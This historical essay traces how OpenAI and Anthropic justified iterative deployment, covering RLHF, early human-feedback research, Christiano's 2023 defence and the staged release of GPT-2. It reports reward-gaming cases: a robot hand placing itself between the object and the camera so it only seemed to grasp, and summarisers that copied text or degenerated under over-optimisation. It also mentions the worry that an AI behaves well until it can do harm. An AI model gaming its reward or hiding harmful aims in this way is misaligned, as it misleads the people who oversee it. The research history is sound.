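# Iterative deployment as OpenAI and Anthropic explained it before and after ChatGPT

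## What iterative deployment claims, and how to tell when a reason was adopted

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successive AI models to users and using the lessons from each release to make the next one safer. OpenAI, which launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, has made it an official principle. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, makes the Claude models. It shares part of the reasoning behind iterative deployment but did not at first release Claude to the public. Both companies train their chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that steers a model towards answers people prefer.

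The labs may have released these models in order to learn from them, or they may have released them for other reasons and adopted the learning reason afterwards. If the wish to learn drove past releases, one would expect a lab to slow down or narrow a release when it has little left to learn from it or the risks grow. Past releases give much weaker grounds for expecting this if the lab supplied the reason later.

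### How RLHF works

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next word of a text, so it makes a poor assistant. When asked to write a story about a princess, the GPT-4 base model usually continues the sentence with something like "who loves horses" instead of writing the story (OpenAI, 2023).

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the recipe for turning such a model into one that answers. They applied it to the language model GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking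 of nine yields 36.

The team used those pairs to train a reward model, a second language model that gives any answer a single score. For a pair in which a person preferred answer A to answer B, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

loss = −ln σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ converts the difference between them into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the difference in scores determines the odds that a person will prefer one answer to the other.

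Suppose the reward model gives A 2 points and B 1 point. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. The reward model is then predicting a 73% chance that a person prefers A, which is coincidentally about how often the OpenAI contractors agreed with one another. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be about 1.31, and training would correct them more strongly. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer doesn't change it.

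Last comes the reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human rates anything at this stage. The quantity to maximise is the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

score − β × ln(p_new / p_start)

In this formula, p_new is the probability that the model now gives that answer, p_start is the probability under the model that had only imitated demonstrations, and β is a number the developers choose. If β is 0.1, an answer that scores 2 and has become 20 times more likely loses about 0.3, which leaves 1.7. A peculiar answer that scores 2.2 but has become a thousand times more likely loses about 0.7, so it ends up lower, at 1.5, despite its higher score. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some of the original text-prediction training,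 because RLHF alone had made the model worse at certain standard language tasks.

The penalty is there because the reward model is a stand-in for people's judgement and can be wrong. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the reward signal a proxy at best, and a model trained too hard against a proxy can score well with bad answers. InstructGPT had a mild form of a similar problem. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters.

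RLHF is now one stage among several in training a chatbot, as Lambert explains, alongside newer methods that reward answers a computer can check.

### Four claims under one name

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early March 2025, sets out the doctrine of iterative deployment in full. It gives the doctrine several purposes: to learn about safety and misuse, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. The passage does not mention money, which was the first reason OpenAI gave for releasing a commercial product nearly five years earlier. In 2020 the company began offering GPT-3 through an API, an interface through which customers use a model that stays on the developer's servers. OpenAI (2020) explained that products were one way to secure enough funding, and added that it wanted to see what problems arise in real use.

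So the case for iterative deployment combines at least four claims: a lab learns from release how people misuse its models, it learns how the training method fails, society gets time to adapt, and the lab earns money for research. It helps to consider these claims separately because they call for different kinds of release.

Learning about misuse requires outsiders with motives of their own. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had prepared for political disinformation but then encountered misuses including spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. Staff might have imagined either of these, but they probably could not have guessed how common they would be.

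Learning how the training method fails is different, because the fault lies in the model and a researcher may be able to find it by talking to the model for an afternoon. The pumpkin answer was found that way. Other faults might appear only in long conversations, or with people very unlike the contractors. Outside users would help find those faults, though how much they would help is an empirical question.

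The claim about society doesn't depend on the developer learning anything. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published after ChatGPT, argued for deploying weaker systems first so that people would have more than one chance to get AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than humans) right. People would see what was coming, and governments would have time to put regulation in place. For this to work, releases must be wide and visible. The argument also assumes that releases don't speed up the AI progress that society needs time to prepare for, and OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment.

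Deployment can earn revenue from paying customers even if the company learns nothing from it. In 2020 OpenAI said the income would help pay for AI research, safety and policy work, so the strength of revenue as a safety argument depends on the share spent on safety.

Bundling the claims makes the doctrine very hard to refute. If a release taught the lab nothing, it still gave society some practice, and if society didn't want the practice, the release still paid for research. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. But someone who wants to know whether learning was the reason for a release has to consider that claim separately from the others.

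### Studying a model without releasing it

Much of the argument for iterative deployment is an argument for working with real, large models instead of theorising about them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how both change as models grow. None of these reasons requires releasing a model to customers. Anthropic said its evidence came mostly from computational experiments, meaning training and testing models. It also said that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and given safety research priority over public deployment. Anthropic may have had other motives too, but a lab evidently can study a model for months without releasing it. Anthropic did add that a safety-minded organisation needs practice in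 building research into real systems. That is closer to an argument for deployment, but it doesn't claim that the public has to be involved.

RLHF also has its own loop, in which developers can collect new comparisons on their latest model, retrain the reward model and repeat the process, using paid contractors and without involving the public. Ouyang and colleagues called their approach iterative, meaning that they were improving the alignment of existing systems (how well the systems do what people intend) and seeing what worked, rather than thinking abstractly about future ones. They listed testing with real customers as a separate lesson.

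Laboratory work and release are less separate than this suggests, though. Most of the InstructGPT prompts came from customers trying earlier versions on OpenAI's website. For the very first version, contractors had to write prompts themselves because people using plain GPT-3 rarely typed instructions. Outside use therefore supplied training material that the lab lacked. But for most of the project, those customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, so access was far more limited than in a general release, where any member of the public can use the model.

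There are many options between the two. In 2022 OpenAI listed private betas, small pilots and the review of each proposed use among its methods. In 2025 it accepted that a model with unacceptable risks might have to stay in a controlled setting or go only to trusted users. A lab that justifies a general release by what it will learn therefore has to argue that a limited release would teach it less, and that the difference is worth the extra risk.

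### Reasons given before and after

A contemporaneous statement records the reason for a decision before or when it is made, while a retrospective statement gives the reason once the outcome is known. The people who made a decision are often the only witnesses to why they made it, so it is tempting to accept their later accounts without question.

Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, tested such accounts by asking chief executives to report their firms' current strategies and, two years later, to recall what those strategies had been. Of the later accounts, 58% disagreed with the earlier ones. Golden thought the causes might be faulty memory or a wish to look good. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined the study and reached a more reassuring conclusion, that researchers can use retrospective reports if the measure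 is reliable enough. That seems fair for a well-designed questionnaire. A company's blog post has no known reliability, so Golden's warning applies to it better than the reassurance does, even if his 58% rate does not.

American administrative law is stricter. In 2020 the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the government's decision to end DACA, a programme that protected from deportation people who had come to the country as children. Nine months after the government made that decision, a new head of the responsible department had offered further reasons for it. The Court refused to consider reasons absent from the original decision, because an agency must defend an action on the reasons it gave when it acted. The problem, the Court said, was "the timing, not the speaker". The rule is about accountability, so the Court did not have to find that the later reasons were insincere. A private company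 has no duty to record its reasons in this way.

Under the ruling, the agency could still have made a new decision and given new reasons for it. Similarly, a reason that OpenAI discovered after one release could be timely for the next, so the timing of a reason has to be checked separately for each release.

Even a dated statement can be hard to date, because it may have been edited later. OpenAI published its API announcement on 11 June 2020 and updated it on 18 September, so the answer about funding may have been written a few months after the launch. The 2025 statement seems to have changed too. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi quoted it as describing a level of caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of current systems, which OpenAI said was its approach to its 2019 model GPT-2. The wording is now "outsized caution", preceded by a phrase about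 safety lessons. The passage was contentious from the start. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and the first-named author of its 2022 *Lessons learned*, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2.

### Four tests

Outsiders can't sit in on a past meeting. Still, a reason that was really at work ought to leave traces, and there are four worth looking for:

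1. The lab stated the reason before the decision.
2. It said what it wanted to learn.
3. It built the means to learn it.
4. It sometimes followed the reason against its commercial interest.

A reason stated early was not simply invented afterwards, but it can be so vague that any outcome fits it. OpenAI's 2020 hope of seeing what challenges arise in real use is that vague. A case OpenAI described in 2022 is much more specific. The company had capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because it feared long disinformation articles. It then ran a pilot of long-form writing and found that the caps had made little difference to how often people broke its rules. The pilot tested a specific concern and gave a result the company had not expected. But OpenAI described the case afterwards, so it is better evidence that the company was able to learn from deployment than that it had planned to.

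Means of learning from deployment are also ambiguous, because a business would want many of them anyway. OpenAI mentioned that its rate limits, introduced to curb spam and misleading content, also helped customers control their expenses. It matters more whether the findings changed the next model or the terms of the next release.

Actions against a company's commercial interest are the hardest evidence to fake. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that bring the sender a penalty if it fails to make good on them. Public promises can qualify, and so can money a company spends up front on testing. OpenAI's 2022 pledge to fund safety research even where it trades off against commercial utility is such a promise, but OpenAI gives up little until the two conflict.

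The sacrifice also has to be one that learning from release would require. Shelving a model shows caution, but it prevents the lab from learning by releasing it. Better evidence would be a lab that kept a release small until it had studied the results, or withdrew a popular model because of what users' experience with it had shown.

Sacrifices also become weaker evidence over time. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how states might reassure one another about powerful AI. They point out that a costly signal loses credibility if the sender's personnel or aims can change, and that sums that look large today may look trivial beside later gains. Both points seem to apply to companies at least as well as to states, so income that a small lab gave up early on is weak evidence of what a much bigger one, under different people, would give up later.

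A team can also come to hold a reason sincerely after it has acted. It might release a model for ordinary commercial reasons, see users do things nobody had foreseen, and come to believe that releasing models is how one learns. The team could not have known beforehand what would surprise it, so it is fairer to expect it to have said early on what it hoped to learn than to have predicted what it would find.

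A reason can also be early without being the one that decided the matter. In 2020 OpenAI gave both funding and learning as reasons for the API, and it may well have meant both. To know which one decided the matter, we would have to know what the company would have done if the API had promised only lessons or only income. There may be no single answer, because people in a company can have different reasons. OpenAI wrote in March 2022 that the InstructGPT models were "not originally motivated by commercial considerations" and had come out of work on long-term alignment problems. Even if that retrospective statement is true, it explains why the researchers trained the models, and the people who decided to sell them could still have had other reasons.

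## 2016 to 2020: why researchers began training models on human feedback

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued that it was usually more productive to treat AI accidents as practical problems with existing machine learning. Much of the public discussion at the time was about superintelligent machines, which nobody knew how to build, and they thought this made the subject needlessly speculative. They listed five problems that were "ready for experimentation today". Their running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which might switch off its own vision if its designers rewarded it for seeing no mess.

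"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is an early argument for finding failure modes on weak systems, since it expects the same problems to matter more as AI improves. It doesn't call for releasing anything. It mentions the growing deployment of AI as a reason to do safety research, and the experiments it proposes run mostly in simulators and games. On how an AI agent should explore its surroundings, it says that more exploration in simulation leaves less opportunity for catastrophe, though some exploration in the real world will probably always be necessary. It also asks whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. The question was meant for robots, but a company deciding whether to release a model in order to learn from it faces a similar choice.

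Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) grew out of a problem that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) called scalable oversight, which is how to train a system towards a goal that is impractical to check often. The paper gave the example of a cleaning robot. The robot should leave an office in a state that a user would be happy with after inspecting it for hours, but nobody can spend hours on every training example. One of the paper's suggestions was to collect a small number of evaluations, train a model to predict them, and use its predictions for everything else. The paper proposed trying such methods on simple balancing tasks, then Atari games, and then tasks like robot locomotion, with a person supplying the rewards. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, were soon doing much of this at OpenAI. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic.

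### A backflip from an hour of feedback

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn a high reward, and a programmer normally has to write the formula for that reward. This is easy for a game with a score but very hard for a task like scrambling an egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced the formula with a reward model that learned from a person's choices. The person watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, picked the better clip in each pair, and kept comparing new clips as the agent changed.

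The reward model scored every moment of a clip, and the team put the two clips' totals, R₁ and R₂, into the same Bradley–Terry formula that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT, with one adjustment. People sometimes click the wrong clip even when the choice is obvious, so the team assumed that 10% of answers were random:

P(first clip preferred) = 0.9 × σ(R₁ − R₂) + 0.05

However far apart the totals are, the prediction never goes above 95%, so one careless click can't distort the scores very much.

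On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The team used 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games, with more mixed results. In the driving game Enduro, contractors rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent outperformed one the team had trained with a comparable algorithm on the game's own score. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level.

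To test the method on a task with no ready-made score, researchers had a simulated one-legged robot learn to do a backflip. It learned from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), its researchers had also spent two hours writing a scoring formula by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip.

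The main result was that human judgement had become cheap enough to use, at least in what Amodei described to reporters as very simple environments (The Register, *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, 2017). People gave feedback on about 0.1% of the agent's interactions, according to the conference version of the paper. The team estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25.

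When the team gathered all its comparisons at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had been trained only on early play and captured only part of the goal. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

In the second failure, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators judged what they saw on the screen, so appearing to grasp the object earned as much reward as grasping it. OpenAI fixed this case by adding thick white lines to help people judge depth. But a fix like this requires somebody to notice the trick first, which would be much harder in a task that people struggle to judge at all.

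### Summaries that copied, and a reversed sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language, using a version of GPT-2. Contractors saw four pieces of text and chose the best. 5,000 of these choices were enough to train the model to continue a story in a cheerful style, and contractors preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time.

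Summarising was harder, and after 60,000 labels the model had mostly learned to copy. Whole sentences from the source made up 71% of its output on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. The contractors liked the copied summaries, preferring them to ones people had written 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. They slightly preferred the even cruder method of using the first three sentences of the text as the summary.

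The researchers, unlike their contractors, thought the human summaries were better. They had told the contractors to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, and a copied sentence usually stays true. When they checked 30 summaries from each model for each source, the copying model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a model that had imitated human summaries. But accuracy can't fully explain why contractors also rejected accurate summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected a shortcut, since a contractor can work very quickly by just looking for copied text. The training looked very successful when judged by the contractors' votes, and the researchers found the problem only by reading the summaries themselves.

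A reorganisation of the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the model trained towards whatever people liked least. This alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the model kept writing natural language. Because the instructions told contractors to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon produced nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished. They suggested letting any contractor halt a training run, much as Toyota's workers can stop a production line by pulling a cord.

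### Better summaries, up to a point

A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) went back to summarizing Reddit posts, with larger models and more careful labelling. They collected comparisons in big batches, trained the contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. On one set of comparisons, contractors agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

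This worked much better. The team used 64,832 comparisons to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). People preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the gain came from the feedback models writing longer summaries. After the team corrected for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model about 65% of the time.

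The team then tested what happens when a model is trained too hard against its reward model. They trained a range of models with progressively weaker drift penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse even as the reward model predicted more gains, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. One Reddit post was by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. An over-trained model's summary of it began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with swearing and a plea for help. The model's summaries of other people's posts followed nearly the same template.

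Anyone could see that this summary was bad. The copying in 2019 was a subtler case of the same weakness, because the contractors themselves approved of the output. By the autumn of 2020, the three projects had together found several of the basic failure modes of RLHF, on small models and without any public users.

### The reasons the teams gave at the time

All three teams mentioned safety before anyone had put RLHF into a product. Their statements therefore record why they developed the method, as they described it at the time, but don't cover why a company would release a model trained with it.

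In 2017 Christiano and colleagues connected their work to worries that AI systems might pursue the wrong goals, and wrote that it would be a significant step "if we could successfully communicate our actual objectives to our agents". DeepMind (2017) likewise warned that getting a goal slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behaviour. Christiano and colleagues also began their paper with the plainer aim of expanding what reinforcement learning can be used for. They reported failures but did not say they had run the experiments to find them. They hoped for practical applications and didn't discuss releasing a model.

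The 2019 team said its work was important "both from a capability and safety perspective". OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) said the researchers wanted to bring safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans", which they saw as the way to get information about human values. They were also looking ahead to amplification and debate, two proposed methods in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard to judge unaided. They drew lessons from the copying and the sign error, but finding failures was again not their stated purpose. They published code, some labels and small trained models, but did not present this as a way to learn about safety from other people's use.

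Stiennon and colleagues came closest to giving failure modes as a reason. They listed "longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems" among their motives, and noted that when a summariser makes things up, the errors are fairly harmless and easy to spot, while more powerful systems would probably make subtler and more serious mistakes. This is at least part of an argument for starting early, while the errors are still visible.

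They were also the only team to discuss release directly, and they advised caution. Because Reddit posts can be offensive or biased, they recommended that the models' potential harms "be thoroughly studied before deploying them in user-facing applications". They also warned that someone could use the same techniques to make a model more manipulative. This advice is compatible with iterative deployment, since a lab can study a model before release and keep learning afterwards. But it isn't evidence that these researchers wanted to release a model in order to learn from it, even though OpenAI had by then been offering GPT-3 through its API for about three months.

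### What Christiano remembered

On 25 January 2023, eight weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, which used RLHF, Christiano defended his research on the method in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Some people who worried about AI risk thought his work had made things worse. Christiano (2023) wrote that he had never considered RLHF a complete solution. He had expected it to run into trouble because people can't always judge the consequences of what an AI does, and because an AI might behave well until it was in a position to do serious harm. But before 2017, he recalled, most researchers he talked to took little interest in these deeper problems because they thought training on human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, such as cost. He worked on RLHF to overcome those practical objections and encourage work on fixing the deeper problems.

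He also argued for learning by doing much more explicitly than the papers had. People can debate how RLHF will eventually fail, he wrote, "but you can learn more by building the system and studying it".

The papers support much of this. The 2017 team's interest in cost, including the price of an Atari run, is what we would expect if they were trying to show that human feedback was practical. Christiano dated his first writing on the subject to 2015, and Amodei and colleagues based much of their discussion of oversight on an informal essay by one of them, probably Christiano. Christiano also remembered that the team had long planned to move on to amplification and debate, and Ziegler and colleagues named both in 2019.

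Other parts of Christiano's 2023 account are harder to find in the earlier papers. In 2017 he and his co-authors didn't present RLHF as a flawed first step whose failures would motivate better methods. For future work, they suggested making it more efficient and applying it to more tasks. None of the three teams gave learning from failures as the main reason for its experiments, although *Concrete Problems* had made the general argument in 2016. This shouldn't count too heavily against him, since researchers seldom set out a multi-year plan in a paper about one experiment. In 2017 and 2019 the researchers also openly valued making AI more capable, while in 2023 Christiano treated added usefulness mostly as a side effect to defend. But he was speaking for himself, and each paper had between six and nine authors.

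He also recalled that the team had polished the result until it seemed "production-ready", and that some members then started applying it in production. The 2020 paper does not mention this production work. It contains advice to study harms first and a complaint that training the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one chip running for 320 days.

### Did the research speed up commercial AI?

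Oliver Habryka objected in a reply on the forum LessWrong that RLHF had removed a bottleneck to commercialisation. He argued that earlier chatbots had failed largely because companies could not stop them from saying embarrassing things, and that RLHF gave developers finer control. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

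Christiano answered that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially, and that his team had done it before then. He also thought RLHF had contributed less to ChatGPT's success than Habryka supposed. He said that ChatGPT was easy to use and built for conversation, and that most people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought a model that only imitated good dialogues would have had a similar effect. He pointed to two versions of GPT-3, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with RLHF, and said the differences between them were real but modest.

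That comparison is useful but not conclusive, because the two versions may have differed in other ways, and a company that fears scandal cares more about the worst answers than the average ones. Habryka later cited Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing, as evidence for his side. He called it economically unviable because it behaved so badly, and he believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. That belief rested on another commenter's guess, and others in the thread thought that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

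Christiano and Habryka ended up closer to agreement than they began, though both said their figures were guesses. Christiano guessed that without the ChatGPT release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Habryka thought RLHF deserved half the credit, which would make its share four to eight weeks by his figures. Christiano later estimated that all his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

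A different commenter thought Christiano's defence undermined itself, because if other people would have invented RLHF anyway, inventing it for the sake of safety had achieved nothing. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters. This seems right, but an early start for safety researchers is also an early start for companies, so whether it was worthwhile depends a lot on what the safety researchers did with the extra time. Christiano conceded that he had expected debate and related methods to start working on models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need. Most of the follow-up work didn't go well on GPT-3, he said, so researchers could have waited and spent the time on methods better suited to small models.

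He was defending the research, not the launch of ChatGPT. He told Habryka it was reasonable to think that releasing ChatGPT had been "a really destructive decision by OpenAI". His main argument, that people learn more by building a system and studying it, would hold even if OpenAI had released none of these models. But his essay also argued that without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer, and the change would be more abrupt when they found out. This argument does depend on the public seeing the results. It is close to OpenAI's later claim that releases give society time to adapt, and none of the three teams had used this argument to justify their work between 2017 and 2020.

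## 2019 to 2021: the reasons OpenAI gave for releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3

The idea of learning from release grew out of separate work at OpenAI on base models, without RLHF, and began with a plan to release less. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI counted publishing most of its research among the public goods it provided, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The Charter is undated, but Clark (2018), testifying for OpenAI to the US House of Representatives on 18 April 2018, described it as recently published.

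OpenAI's Charter gives reasons for building powerful models, but it does not propose releasing them to learn how to make later ones safe. When it connects safety with publication, it gives safety as a reason to withhold work. OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over AI's effects, and that it would need substantial resources. It also worried that a late race to AGI could leave no time for precautions.

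*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021, traces the growing worry about publication partly to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. The report, written by academics and OpenAI staff, asked whether researchers should sometimes withhold or delay their findings. An OpenAI employee who co-wrote it told Shevlane that talking about publication norms was easier than acting on them. OpenAI was by then developing GPT-2. A senior employee remembered staff trying it out and wondering whether they had made "deep fakes for text". He also remembered people telling him not to release it before the US midterm elections in November 2018.

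### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It was a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on text from 8 million web pages. When researchers gave it two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it generated a continuation that included a name for the species and a fictional biologist from the University of La Paz who had found their valley.

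OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company was withholding the full GPT-2 model because people might use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. Its examples included misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and phishing. OpenAI released a much smaller version instead, and also withheld the dataset and training code.

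OpenAI called this an experiment, and it was testing a way of publishing. It was not sure the decision was right, but it expected that AI researchers would eventually need norms for such cases and hoped to give them a case study. It also knew that other groups could reproduce the model. Withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time for discussion. In February OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy again in six months but did not announce a series of larger releases.

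In May, OpenAI added an update introducing staged release, in which a developer publishes a family of models gradually. OpenAI wanted to give people time to study the models and discuss their effects on society, and to "evaluate the impacts of release after each stage". This is an early form of the learning rationale, since OpenAI meant the consequences of one release to inform the next. OpenAI gave this explanation after the first stage, so it is contemporaneous only with the last three.

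| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI did alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Withheld the full model, dataset and training code |
| May | 355 million | Shared the two larger versions privately with partners |
| August | 774 million | Published a report and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published a detector for GPT-2's text |

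(OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Staged release differs from iterative deployment because OpenAI already had all four versions of GPT-2 when it announced the model, as VentureBeat later reported. OpenAI could use what it learned from the small version to delay or cancel the release of a larger one, but not to change how it had trained the larger one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (August 2019, revised November 2019) accordingly presents the gaps between releases as time for analysing risks and benefits. An outside review, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), similarly describes the strategy as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

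### What nine months of study found

In August OpenAI named four partners that were analysing both the new 774-million-parameter model and the unreleased full one. Cornell University was studying whether people fall for machine-written disinformation, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute was studying how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon was building tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin was studying how easily software could detect GPT-2's text after the model was trained further on a particular subject.

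The Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. In the post announcing the release of a larger model, OpenAI said such results made it generally more cautious about releasing language models.

By November the Cornell team had scored three sizes of the model on a scale up to 10. The 355-million-parameter model got 6.07, the 774-million one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small difference between the 774-million model and the full one, 0.19 points, made it more inclined to release the full model. That was a reasonable inference, but the 774-million model, which OpenAI had already released in August, had scored 0.65 points higher than the 355-million one.

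OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds would correctly flag 95 of them, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 posts that people wrote. About five in six flagged posts would then be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the detector would wrongly flag about ten posts and correctly flag nearly 100.

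The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to their purposes. They trained versions on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and these produced synthetic propaganda for each ideology.

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Anyone can run a published model on their own computer, where the developer can't see how it is used, so finding no misuse was fairly weak evidence that there was none.

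Most of the measurements came from OpenAI and partners who had the full model before the public did. The public releases showed no visible misuse, produced examples of useful applications such as code completion, and led to some detection research by outsiders. Much of this learning would have been possible with limited access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommended that a neutral third party decide who gets early access, partly because auditors might otherwise worry about losing it if they shared unflattering results.

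There is some evidence that OpenAI meant the findings to affect its decision. In August it planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change this. It didn't say how bad a finding would have to be, and the Middlebury result did not stop the release. OpenAI also gave a reason for finishing the release that didn't depend on the findings. Other groups had released larger models since August, but OpenAI said it was continuing with its "original staged release plan" to give the field a complete test case, though it had announced no such plan in February.

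### The case against withholding it

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic language researchers had been mostly hostile. They said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to generate hype. Howard disagreed with the first complaint. He thought that although GPT-2 was mainly a bigger version of an earlier model, showing that something can be done is often the most important step in developing a technology.

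He was less sure about withholding the model, and ended up undecided. He estimated that another group could train it in a month on 80 graphics chips for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. So OpenAI had probably given people at least a couple of months to prepare, which he thought was worthwhile. But a foreign government trying to swing an election could easily find $100,000, while many of the people who might build defences could not.

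By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had recreated an open version, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for identifying their own text (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told the magazine that staged release wasn't very useful in this case because the model was too easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent.

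OpenAI's answer was close to Huyen's second point. Jack Clark, by then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that a field hoping to build AGI would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. If there were none, he said, researchers had to produce their own evidence.

This is a decent reply to the charge that GPT-2 wasn't dangerous, because a rehearsal can be worthwhile even when nothing is at stake. It is a weaker defense of the claim that withholding the model prevented harm. Shevlane concluded that other groups had undercut the staged release, since the methods were not new and the computing was affordable. He also thought the staged release would have worked better if academics had had a better way to study the model. The objection about copying therefore seems stronger than the one about hype, though OpenAI had conceded from the first day that others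 could copy the model and had claimed only to be gaining time.

Staged release also depends on the model not leaking early. In 2022 Stability AI tried to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the model, but it leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Three reasons for an API

GPT-3 was another base model, with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. This time OpenAI tried to avoid attention. The senior employee told Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper for months and deliberately made it dull, partly out of concern about AGI. The paper appeared in May 2020 without a blog post. About two weeks later OpenAI launched the API, its first commercial product, and GPT-3 became one of the most hyped AI systems of its time.

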